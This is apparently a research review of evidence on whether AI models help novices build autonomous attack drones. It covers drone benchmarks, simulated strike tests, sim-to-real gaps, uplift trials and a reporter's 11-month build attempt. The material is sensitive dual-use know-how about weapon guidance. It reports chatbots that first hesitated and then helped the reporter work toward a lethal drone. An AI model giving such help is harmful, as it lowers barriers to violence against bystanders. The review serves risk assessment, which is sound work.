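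|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77.5% | 51.2% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 40.0% | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.8% | 18.8% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B after further training | 35.0% | 27.5% | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The real-drone results are imprecise because each group had only ten flights. Zero successes in ten flights is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 31%. But Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop from nine successes to none is too large to attribute to chance.

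### Why steering fails

Delay was the main problem for the largest models. They could usually recognise the target, but Gemini 3.7 Flash typically took 3.5 seconds per decision and Claude Opus 5 took 2.9. On the real drone, the video and control links added to the delay, and both models lost moving targets that they had often tracked in simulation.

These targets moved slowly, at 0.15 metres a second in the real flights, roughly a tenth of normal walking pace. They covered about half a metre while Gemini 3.7 Flash made one decision, whereas a person walking normally would cover about five metres. The failures therefore occurred under conditions far easier than following someone down a street.

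Small open-weight models, by contrast, often failed because they did not declare that they had arrived. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to the target in 63% of simulated attempts but succeeded in only 21%. Park and colleagues link this to how well models follow standing instructions. Across the nine models without special training, scores on a separate instruction-following test were closely related to how often a model declared its arrival after reaching the target.

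Other models declared too often that they had found the target. An attempt counts as a success if at least one declaration is right, however many are wrong. Qwen3.5-27B averaged about 39 declarations per attempt and the specially trained small model about 12, compared with 2.5 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of Qwen3.5-27B's failed attempts contained declarations, all made too far from the target or with the target out of view. A DroneCATS success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether any single declaration can be trusted, and false declarations matter as much as correct ones when a drone might hurt someone.

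The specially trained version of Cosmos3-Edge-2B, a small open-weight model from Nvidia, did best overall on the real drone. It succeeded in 11 of 20 flights, against nine for Gemini 3.7 Flash and six for Claude Opus 5, and Park and colleagues attribute much of this to its speed. The most capable general model is not always the best at steering, and risk assessments that cover only the largest models could miss this. But the drone team of a large technology company did this training, on a cluster of 32 data-centre processors, and wrote the control software that turns each model's decisions into flight. A non-expert would have neither the training skills nor the control software.

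Park and colleagues also had models direct two real drones at once, each flown by another model. The drones had to find three numbers in a room and fly to the object marked with their sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six attempts, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. In five of the nine failures, the drones did not find and read all the numbers, and in three more the models misread the numbers or added them incorrectly. This gives some support to the idea, raised in the Carnegie essay, that a language model could coordinate several drones, though a slow puzzle in a single room is very different from the battlefield the essay describes.

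### How much the simulator matters

DroneCATS also measures the gap between simulated and real flight. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 71% of attempts in one simulator, 46% in another and 30% on the real drone. The scenes differed, so the move to real hardware doesn't explain the whole drop. Park and colleagues attribute part of the difference in scores to the first simulator running about eleven times slower than real time. A model that took four seconds to decide lost only about 0.4 seconds of simulated flight, which made slow models look much more capable than they would be in the air.

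Success rates in simulation still partly predicted success rates in flight. Across the 20 combinations of model and task that Park and colleagues tested in both, the rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A risk assessor can use simulation to tell strong models from weak ones, but should not expect a real drone to achieve the same success rates.

The scores also depend on the software around the model. Park and colleagues' set-up solved 22 of their 40 tasks, while the set-up from another benchmark, MissionBench, solved 13. They also note that the strongest models had reached 100% on the tasks of *See, Point, Fly*, an earlier test. In that test, an outside rule ended the flight by checking the drone's final position and view, so the models did not have to detect that the drone had arrived.

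Gemini 3.7 Flash reached still targets in nine of ten real flights, so Andon Labs' remark that models are really bad at steering is now too strong for such targets. The remark holds better for moving targets, where Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 together succeeded in only two of 20 flights. On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person better than the reference software did. The comparison is loose because the models, drones and rooms differed, but the better result from software is what one would expect if delay is the main obstacle, since a finished program does not have to wait for a language model before each movement.

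## Simulated tests of weapon-guidance software

Drone-Bench measures whether software can find a person indoors and follow them slowly. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published three tests that more closely resemble weapon use. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities of AI models, had models write software for a simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle, drop a load on a target, or reach a destination while satellite positioning was unreliable. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff had already found people using AI models for such work, so the company uses the simulations to show how the relevant abilities are developing rather than to prove that the threat is real.

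### How the tests worked

Each model worked alone from a written brief. It wrote flight software, tested it in a simulated flight, and received the outcome and a record of the flight, roughly what an engineer would collect from a real test. It could then revise the software before the next flight. Conditions varied slightly between flights, so a model could not succeed by memorising one scene.

In the strike test, each model had five trials in each of nine settings. Each trial consisted of twelve launches, for a total of 540 per model. In the easiest setting, the target was a parked vehicle that stood out from its surroundings. In the hardest ones, the vehicle was difficult to see, stood among lookalikes or moved evasively.

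The strike rate is the share of launches that hit the vehicle, including early launches made while the model was still working on its software. A model that missed three times and then hit nine times would score 75%, even if its finished software never missed. The strike rate therefore reflects both how quickly a model reached a working solution and how good that solution was.

Anthropic reports drone results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two models from its Mythos class, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Anthropic designed and ran these tests itself, whereas Andon Labs ran Drone-Bench.

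### Strike rates

| Model | Parked, easily seen vehicle | Same vehicle, moving | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Opus 5's 80% hit rate in the easiest setting and its 20% rate overall would each be misleading if quoted alone. Every setting had the same number of launches, so the easiest one supplied a little under half of Opus 5's strikes. When the vehicle was hard to tell from the background, only Opus 5 hit it at all, in 8% of launches. The hardest settings were essentially unsolved. The overall rate also depends on Anthropic's choice of settings, and the same software would have scored higher if more of them had been easy.

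Five trials per setting is a small sample, and the twelve launches within a trial are not independent, because they use successive versions of one program. Kimi K3's 15% could mean either that all five trials produced an occasional hit or that one trial hit with 75% of its launches and the other four never hit. The difference between the two Mythos models in the easiest setting could easily be chance. Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 is less likely to be chance, because it was also large when the vehicle was moving.

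When the drone had to drop a load on a still target, the best models succeeded on nearly every flight. In the hardest setting of this test, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, on 28% of flights. In the navigation test, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when nothing interfered with satellite positioning, but no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

A model's results in one field did not predict its rank in another. Opus 5 was better than both Mythos models at hitting the vehicle, but in another test in the same publication, both were much more accurate than Opus 5 at working out where a photograph was taken.

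### How far open-weight models lag

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot block a request or close an account. Anthropic's new classifiers against weapons work protect only its own service. The capability gap between open-weight and leading models therefore matters a great deal for this threat model, and in these tests its size varied by task.

Opus 5 hit the parked vehicle about five times as often as Kimi K3, and about twelve times as often across all settings. The gap was much smaller when the drone had to drop a load. Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights against a still target. Against a slowly moving target, it succeeded on 53%, compared with 76% for Opus 5. In navigation, Kimi K3 flew competently without interference but failed in every setting with interference.

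Anthropic warns against mistaking the gap for safety and expects it to close eventually. The load-dropping results support this warning, but the gap still made a large practical difference under the conditions of the strike tests. Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model with reported drone results, so the results cannot show how fast the gap is closing.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) found a similarly variable gap on a harmless task, in which language models wrote code to make a small robot arm move household objects. With the same supporting software, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 85% of 60 simulated attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 77%. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo v2.6 Pro reached 65% and 55%. All four could leave the grasping to a program trained for it. Without that program, GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 67% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 30%, which widened the gap between them from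 20 points to 37.

The grasping program also scored 53% with no language model, so MiMo v2.6 Pro added almost nothing to it. A weak model's good result can come more from the tools around it than from the model. Testing models without such tools may overstate the practical advantage of the strongest ones.

### From simulation to real flight

None of the strike rates comes from a real aircraft. The simulation gap is the difference between how software performs in simulation and on real hardware. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define it for a given piece of software as:

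gap = | J(simulation) − J(reality) |

J is the software's expected score in each environment. The two environments always differ, but the gap can still be small if the software tolerates the differences. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drone-racing software that beat human champions after being trained with the help of simulation. They also warn that software can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. Anthropic's models developed their software in the same simulator that scored it, so their results may partly come from exploiting its errors.

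Anthropic calls the lack of hardware tests a clear limitation, and the size of the gap between simulated and real performance is unknown for its strike test. Hickok measured this gap for the robot arm by running five systems on the same 45 arrangements of objects, first in simulation and then on a real table. None of the systems had trained on data from the real set-up.

| System | Simulation | Real arm |
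|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with the grasping program | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 (the grasping program alone) | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

All five did worse on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. The success rate fell by more than half for two of them and by about a quarter for the best. No fixed correction would therefore convert a simulated rate into a real one, even for systems doing the same job in the same room. Some of the losses had mundane causes. For example, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the arm knocked it out of place.

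A drone differs from a robot arm in many ways, so these numbers do not apply directly to Opus 5's 80%. They do agree with the DroneCATS results, in which simulation roughly predicted how the models ranked but not their success rates. Anthropic relies on the ranking when it argues that the tests are informative because stronger models pass where weaker ones fail. The ranking is also uncertain, since Hickok compared only five systems in one real environment.

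*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) also cites performance losses as high as 24–30% when software that relies on cameras moves from simulation to the real world. Performance can fall sharply even between simulated environments. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) reports that drone software trained on a benchmark called OpenFly succeeded in 33.2% of attempts in environments it had seen and 10.7% in new ones. Anthropic varied the launches in its tests but ran them all in its own simulated world.

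Anthropic says that its simulated images are far simpler than what a real camera records, which makes the task easier for the software, but that some of the harder settings may be more difficult than their real equivalents. Real equipment can also be better than the equipment it simulated. The simulation could therefore overstate how well the software would perform in the easy settings and understate it in the hard ones.

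### Floor or ceiling

Anthropic argues that readers should treat the results as a lower bound. The models had no internet access, no collection of complete solutions and no person closely studying the flight records. A motivated user could have all of these and could also test on a real drone. Anthropic adds that the weaker models were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner could help correct with web research and real flights.

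Hickok advises, based on his own measurements, reading simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. This is compatible with Anthropic's floor because Hickok's bound applies to finished software that someone moves to real hardware unchanged, while the floor applies to what a person could develop with the model's help and more resources than the test allowed. Unchanged software would probably do worse in the air than its simulated score, but a capable person who kept improving it through real flights might eventually exceed that score.

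Hickok's results also give the floor argument some direct support. The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded in 35% of attempts when it commanded the arm's movements directly, 67% when it wrote code to control the arm, and 85% when it also had the grasping program. Its 35% success rate was therefore far below what it could help a better system achieve. But an experienced researcher chose and connected those tools.

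The lower bound is much less reliable for a non-expert, because the test also supplied help that such a person would lack. As with Drone-Bench, specialists had already defined the problem, built the simulator and arranged for an exact measurement after every launch. Internet access and a real drone would not necessarily make up for losing that help.

The strike test also left out searching for the target vehicle and deciding whether it was the right one. The drone began in the air with the vehicle in view, and Anthropic had marked the vehicle for the model in advance. The software only had to keep track of the vehicle and reach it, which resembles the final stretch that AI-equipped drones in Ukraine already fly by themselves. The load-dropping test did require a search, though the model knew roughly where to look.

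Choosing a target is a separate ability, and current models are unreliable at it. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes research by Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. In its simulated scenarios, models from several developers regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets. Vals had the models judge images themselves, so its findings do not measure the error rate of recognition software that a model might write. They do show why the rate at which a drone hits a marked vehicle should not be treated as the success rate of a whole autonomous mission.

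### Why a model's score is not a novice's score

Anthropic says it did not measure uplift. It also reports no human baseline for the drone tests, although it did compare the models with competitive GeoGuessr players at working out where photographs were taken. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether 80% is a good result. A drone engineer with the same brief and twelve launches might hit the parked vehicle nearly every time, or might do worse than Opus 5.

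Uplift is the success rate of people who have a model divided by the success rate of people who do not, so it cannbe calculated from the score of a model working alone. As an invented example, suppose a model alone succeeds in 80% of launches. Non-experts using it might reach 90% if they catch some of its errors, or 20% if they describe the task badly and cannot tell good code from bad. If non-experts without it reach 10% by adapting published software, the uplift would be 9 in the first case and 2 in the second. Anthropic's results do not rule out either case.

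To be sure of matching the model's own score by handing over the whole task, a non-expert would need a test environment like Anthropic's, in which the model can launch, measure and revise without help. With a physical drone, the person has to launch it and report what happened, so their mistakes affect the result.

Experiments in biology show that how well a model performs alone can differ from how well a novice performs with its help. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models did far better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not improve novices' completion of the main sequence of tasks.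 Few people in either group completed it, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people.

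## Controlled experiments with people who lack the skills

A human uplift experiment tests how beginners perform with a language model, which none of the drone tests described so far did. Researchers recruit people of similar skill, randomly assign them to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and compare how the two groups do. Their results provide both numbers in the uplift ratio.

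Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. For example, they may be more determined or better with computers. When researchers assign the model at random, these differences tend to even out as the groups grow. Testing the same person with and without the model would not solve the problem, because they would learn from the first attempt.

Other kinds of evidence lack a group of people using AI, a group working without it, or both. Benchmarks that test a model working alone have neither group. Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026) follows one reporter who worked with chatbots for 11 months, but nobody made the same attempt without them. Cases of observed misuse have no comparison group either, so nobody knows how far the user would have got with only forums and manuals.

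The method has its own weaknesses. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. Control groups in these studies varied widely. Some had only basic internet search while others could consult human experts, so the same model would appear more useful in the first kind of study. Volunteers also differ from attackers in motive and persistence. A study usually tests one route to a goal, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on another.

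Participants' skill with AI also complicates the results. One interviewee expected a person who had never used a chatbot to gain little from one, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. An uplift figure therefore describes a specific group of people using a specific model at the time of the test.

### No published experiment on drones

No published experiment appears to have compared non-experts building or programming a drone with and without a language model. The nearest studies are *Chat with UAV* (2025) and *Hand by Hand* (2025). In the first, 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots watched recorded flights and judged different ways of controlling the aircraft. *Hand by Hand* trained 36 people who had never flown, half of them with an assistant driven by a language model, and compared how well the two groups learned to fly, a skill that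 autonomous drones do not require.

Someone may have run such an experiment without publishing it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. But uplift trials of any kind were rare at AI companies until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic, and that trial concerned biological weapons.

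### Programming a robot dog

The closest published comparison is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), which used a robot dog. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience, spent a day trying to make the robot fetch a beach ball. The company randomly assigned four of them to a team with Claude and four to a team without it.

The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its sensors and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

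The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball fully autonomously, though the robot programmed with Claude's help could find the ball, go to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to connect, and online information about them was sometimes wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest way. They still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. This supports the idea that models help most with choosing among published methods.

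Once the team without Claude had a video connection, they wrote their steering program and worked out the robot's position faster than the other team. The Claude team's steering program was easier to use, however, because it showed live video instead of occasional still images. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. They had almost solved the positioning task, but their plot had its coordinates flipped. They switched to another approach, which failed, and later went back to fix the original. Members of both teams suspected that the people without Claude had learned more about the software, which would matter when something broke.

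Claude did not prevent a simple human mistake either. The team using it told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone.

### How much eight people can show

People on a team share their discoveries and mistakes, so Project Fetch compared two results rather than eight. Even if Claude had made no difference, one team would probably have been faster, and about half the time it would have been the team with Claude. The speed difference is large, and the observed reasons for it make sense, but the experiment can't reliably estimate how much faster Claude makes a team.

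The participants' employer also affects the result, because all of them used Claude every day. Those who lost access to it said this felt strange. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI, because those with a model would need time to learn to use it and those without one would be less disoriented. The hint, however, reduced the measured difference by helping the slower team.

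The participants in Project Fetch were new to robots but worked in AI research and engineering. They could read code, recognise an error message and tell when a program was doing the wrong thing. Someone without these skills might gain more from a model that writes the program, or might be unable to turn its code into a working system. The results don't show which would happen.

The robot also arrived assembled and able to walk. Anthropic notes that controlling existing hardware is different from designing and building new hardware. The equivalent for drones would be programming a finished aircraft that already flies steadily.

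### The second phase removed the people

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic found that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. The model did the rest, in three separate trials.

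| Measure | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for four tasks both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for those four and one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

In less than a year, the hardest early obstacle had become routine, and the model's times varied little between trials. By then, the user's programming skill made almost no difference on these tasks.

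Opus 4.7 still failed at autonomous fetching. It could get the robot behind the ball but could not control it well enough to return the ball to the start. A researcher with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers successfully programmed this step. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it too, given more time and better supporting software.

The second phase did not measure uplift, because no new group of people attempted the tasks with or without Opus 4.7. The model was almost 19 times as fast as the team that had used Claude, and a beginner who can hand over an entire task might get most of that speedup. The model failed at the last step, which still depended on experience, and the 2025 and 2026 results provide no evidence of how much a beginner would gain there.

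### A trial in a biology laboratory

The best-designed comparison of novices with and without AI comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* followed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked independently on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

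The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The researchers blocked these models for the internet group, and only four of its members later reported occasional use of AI tools. The other group had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off.

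The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

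The result is uncertain because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The researchers later combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

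### Help that does not reach the end

The trial also recorded how far people got within each task. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded stages but did not complete the core sequence more often. Both results can be true because, under the completion formula, a gain at one step adds little to the chance of completing the whole sequence while other steps remain hard.

Suppose three independent tasks have success rates of 70%, 30% and 30%. Then 6.3% of people would complete all three, or about five in a group of 77. If a model raised the first rate to 87.5%, 7.9% would complete all three, or about six people. A trial of this size would have almost no chance of detecting this difference, even though the improvement on the first task is substantial.

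The results fit this pattern fairly well. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks. 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it. On a harder task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as people without it.

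If a model multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the completion rate by about 2.7. The later analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the help probably did not compound across steps.

People with access to a capable model also did not necessarily use it well. Those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

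Novices gained more in the computer-based tests by Zhang and colleagues, where those with language models in some cases outperformed even experts. These novices were new to biology, but not necessarily to computing. Zhang and colleagues gave the coding tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could already program in Python. Only ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they took the written and multiple-choice tests. The coding results therefore don't show what a person who has never programmed could do with a model.

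### A trial of cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether beginners gain more from AI tools than people with technical skills do. The research organisation RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools and half did not. The tasks included three complete attack sequences and questions about individual steps.

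Almost nobody completed the harder sequences, with or without AI, and most estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. That would fit the view that unskilled people gain most, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited. The uplift ratio also depends on the completion rate without AI. An 18-point rise from 2% to 20% would be an uplift of 10, while one from 60% to 78% would be an uplift of 1.3.

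The AI tools helped novices most with the first questions in each sequence. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this to mean that the tools helped novices get started, through some mixture of teaching them basic skills and motivating them to continue. In the biology trial, participants with AI similarly got through more of the steps but did not complete the tasks more often. If a model has the same effect on people trying to build drones, more of them may begin and get part of the way, even if few finish.

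The biology trial ran with the safety classifiers switched off, so it comes closer to measuring what a model could contribute. In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, which made them less efficient, so its results are closer to what an ordinary user would get from the model.

The cyber results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. People using 2025 chatbots had mostly failed the harder challenges in eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install such an agent could now do these tasks. However, researchers supervised the agents instead of a new group of novices, and the target systems had no active defenders. Even so, an uplift study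 of chatbots that only give advice can badly underestimate how much novices could do with agents that carry out the work.

### Carrying the results over to drones

The biology trial may understate what AI could do for someone building a drone. A laboratory worker has to perform every step by hand, however good the instructions are. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for untrained people in biology. But much of the work on an autonomous drone is software, which a model can write and test without the user learning anything. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, as the second phase of Project Fetch and the repeated cyber challenges show.

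There are also reasons to expect less uplift for drones than these experiments suggest. The biology trial provided an equipped laboratory and materials, allowed unlimited attempts, and tested each task separately. A person building a drone would have to obtain the parts, make them work together and pay for each crash. The robot dog was easier still, since it could already walk and mistakes rarely damaged it. The help drone hobbyists already share would also lower the uplift ratio, even if AI enabled more people to build such a drone.

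## Reporters who tried it with chatbots

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter, spent 11 months trying to build an autonomous drone with advice from chatbots. He worked without the separate tasks, supplied equipment and time limit that beginners had in the controlled trials. He describes the attempt in *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in August 2026 alongside a video made with Mother Jones. The attempt produced one self-guided flight, which ended in a crash, and no working weapon.

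### The attempt

Smith has reported on business, the environment and other subjects for 30 years. Mother Jones describes him as having "zero engineering background" and the technical ability of an 11th grader. He resembles the non-expert in the threat model, except that he did not intend to hurt anyone. Before he began, he believed that almost anybody could already obtain a lethal autonomous weapon, and he wanted to make a documentary demonstrating it.

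He used four popular assistants, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, which hesitated at first and then helped.

After months of work on the aircraft, Smith set aside one day for programming. By the end of that day, he writes, the drone's computer could recognise a type of moving object and track it precisely. He doesn't report how often the software lost the object or picked the wrong one, so its reliability is unknown.

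The physical work went slowly. One order never arrived, and wiring diagrams were wrong or did not exist. Smith found the chatbots bad at guessing that he had put a single wire in the wrong place. Beginners have the same difficulty tracing software errors.

He turned to drone experts for help, hired a young man who knew about circuits and remote-control vehicles, and got advice from specialists in Africa and South Asia. He then hired a local expert to interpret what the African freelancer had told him. Human advice was sometimes wrong too, and the South Asian adviser made a couple of mistakes.

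In late July 2026, after the drone had tipped over or tumbled along the ground several times, Smith managed to fly it by radio control and land it gently. He then let it fly a pre-set route by itself. It followed the route accurately over the ground and came back to within a few feet of its starting point, but it climbed hundreds of feet on the way and hit the ground at full speed.

That flight tested whether the drone could follow a route. Smith describes no flight in which it searched for, recognised or followed anything, so the tracking software, which had worked well on the ground, remained unproven in the air. The threat model involves a drone doing all of these things in one mission, and Smith's drone was further from that than the "almost" in his title suggests.

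### How much of it was AI

Smith was a non-expert, but the group that built his drone included people who understood electronics and drones. It is unclear how much of the aircraft came from the chatbots' advice, the hired helpers, or what Smith had learned along the way. The chatbots' contribution to the software is clearer, because Smith mentions no human help on the day he programmed it. He needed paid experts mainly for the hardware, which suggests that the chatbots' advice was least adequate there.

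There was also no comparison without AI. Another reporter with the same budget and helpers, but only hobbyist forums for advice, might have finished sooner or might never have got a drone to fly.

The time Smith spent on each kind of work doesn't show how much AI helped him either. The software took one day, about 0.3% of the 11 months, so getting it instantly would hardly have shortened the project. But without a chatbot, he might have needed months to learn to write the same program, or given up. AI may therefore have helped him a great deal with the software while doing little for his chance of finishing. The biology trial found a similar gap between making progress and finishing.

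The models also changed during the project. If the 11 months ended with the July flight, Smith began around September 2025. Anthropic ran the two phases of Project Fetch over roughly the same period. Its best model couldn't connect to the robot dog in the first phase, but connecting was routine by the second. Smith doesn't record which version of a chatbot gave him which advice. Some of the bad advice may have come from models that their developers have since replaced, and someone starting today would have better models from the first day.

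Smith also had advantages that an attacker would lack. A reporter can hire strangers, phone a professor and bring a videographer to a test flight. If someone planning violence involved as many people over 11 months, any of them could become suspicious and call the police.

### What one attempt can show

Smith had to deal with late deliveries, faulty wiring, wind and broken propellers. The simulations have none of these, and the volunteers in Project Fetch started with a robot that could already walk. Smith also kept going for much longer than a volunteer in a one-day experiment.

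Smith's failure, though a single case, is enough to disprove the theory he started from, that such weapons were available to anyone who could use a screwdriver, a laptop and WiFi. He could use all three, and he also had expert help.

A single case cannot provide a success rate, though. One failed attempt is compatible with a true success rate of up to 97.5%, and if Smith had succeeded, the true rate could still have been as low as 2.5%. His crash is therefore weak evidence about the risk, as a success would have been.

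A single case can be more reliable when an outsider observes it. MIT's *How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* describes how Lynch, a novice coder, used a language model to build a prototype application for service members. The prototype lacked some planned functions and was not secure enough for its intended use. Niss, who observed the work, saw Lynch greatly lower his expectations as he learned what the technology could do.

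Niss was still impressed, and concluded that these tools could help people without technical skills explain problems and possible solutions to experts, which is a more modest role than replacing the experts. Lynch was also only one person, and nobody attempted the same project without a model, but the account does not depend entirely on his own memory and judgement, unlike Smith's, which mostly does.

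Smith's publishers also had a cause. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits support from the Future of Life Institute, which produced *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of drones that choose whom to kill. Smith discusses the film at length and calls for regulation of AI. Mother Jones used the title *AI helped me build a killer drone*, leaving out the word "almost".

None of this is a reason to doubt that the drone crashed. Smith had hoped to show how easy the task was, so his admission of failure is more believable than a claim of success would have been. The campaigning purpose matters more for the conclusions. Whether Smith succeeded matters a great deal for assessing the risk, but Mother Jones says the question is no longer whether he did but "who else is asking". That is a question about intent, and Smith's project provides no evidence on it.

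### Is success near?

Smith says the outcome will almost certainly reverse "now, or next year, or within a few years" unless effective regulation arrives. Such a wide range of dates makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

He has a reasonable argument for it. He writes that an autonomous attack drone is frightening because of the software that picks a target and decides to strike, and that AI is best at writing software. He got some of that software in a day, and models have become much better at coding since he began.

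Most of his evidence weighs against his forecast. The aircraft took him months, and for much of that time he felt a chatbot could not have taught him to build a backyard shack. Better code would not have fixed the misplaced wire. For his forecast to come true, models would also have to become much better at guiding a beginner through physical assembly and at finding faults the beginner has not noticed.

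By the time of the final crash, the drone could fly and navigate. Smith blames the crash on the drone's lack of any sense of altitude, which does not sound like an assembly fault. Errors like this may become rarer as models improve, so the crash is weaker evidence against his forecast than the months of trouble before it.

The experts in the article don't settle the question. Edward Lee, a professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of "disaster" if capable technology is cheap and unrestricted. But he was responding to the chatbots' willingness to help, while Smith was still preparing to build, so he was not judging the result.

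Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London and a critic of autonomous weapons, told Smith that full autonomy is not very reliable in Ukraine and that armies there seldom use it. If trained engineers with wartime budgets struggle to make autonomy reliable, a beginner is unlikely to do better soon. But a terrorist might not need a weapon as reliable as an army does, since one successful attack could be enough.

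### The drone on NBC News

In August 2026, NBC News reported on a far more successful flight. A cheap consumer drone followed a person indoors, through doorways and around lamps, using software built with AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a brief on the NBC report, attributes the flight to "a new evaluation" and describes it as "(mostly) human-free". The brief names no organisation and does not explain what people did during the flight.

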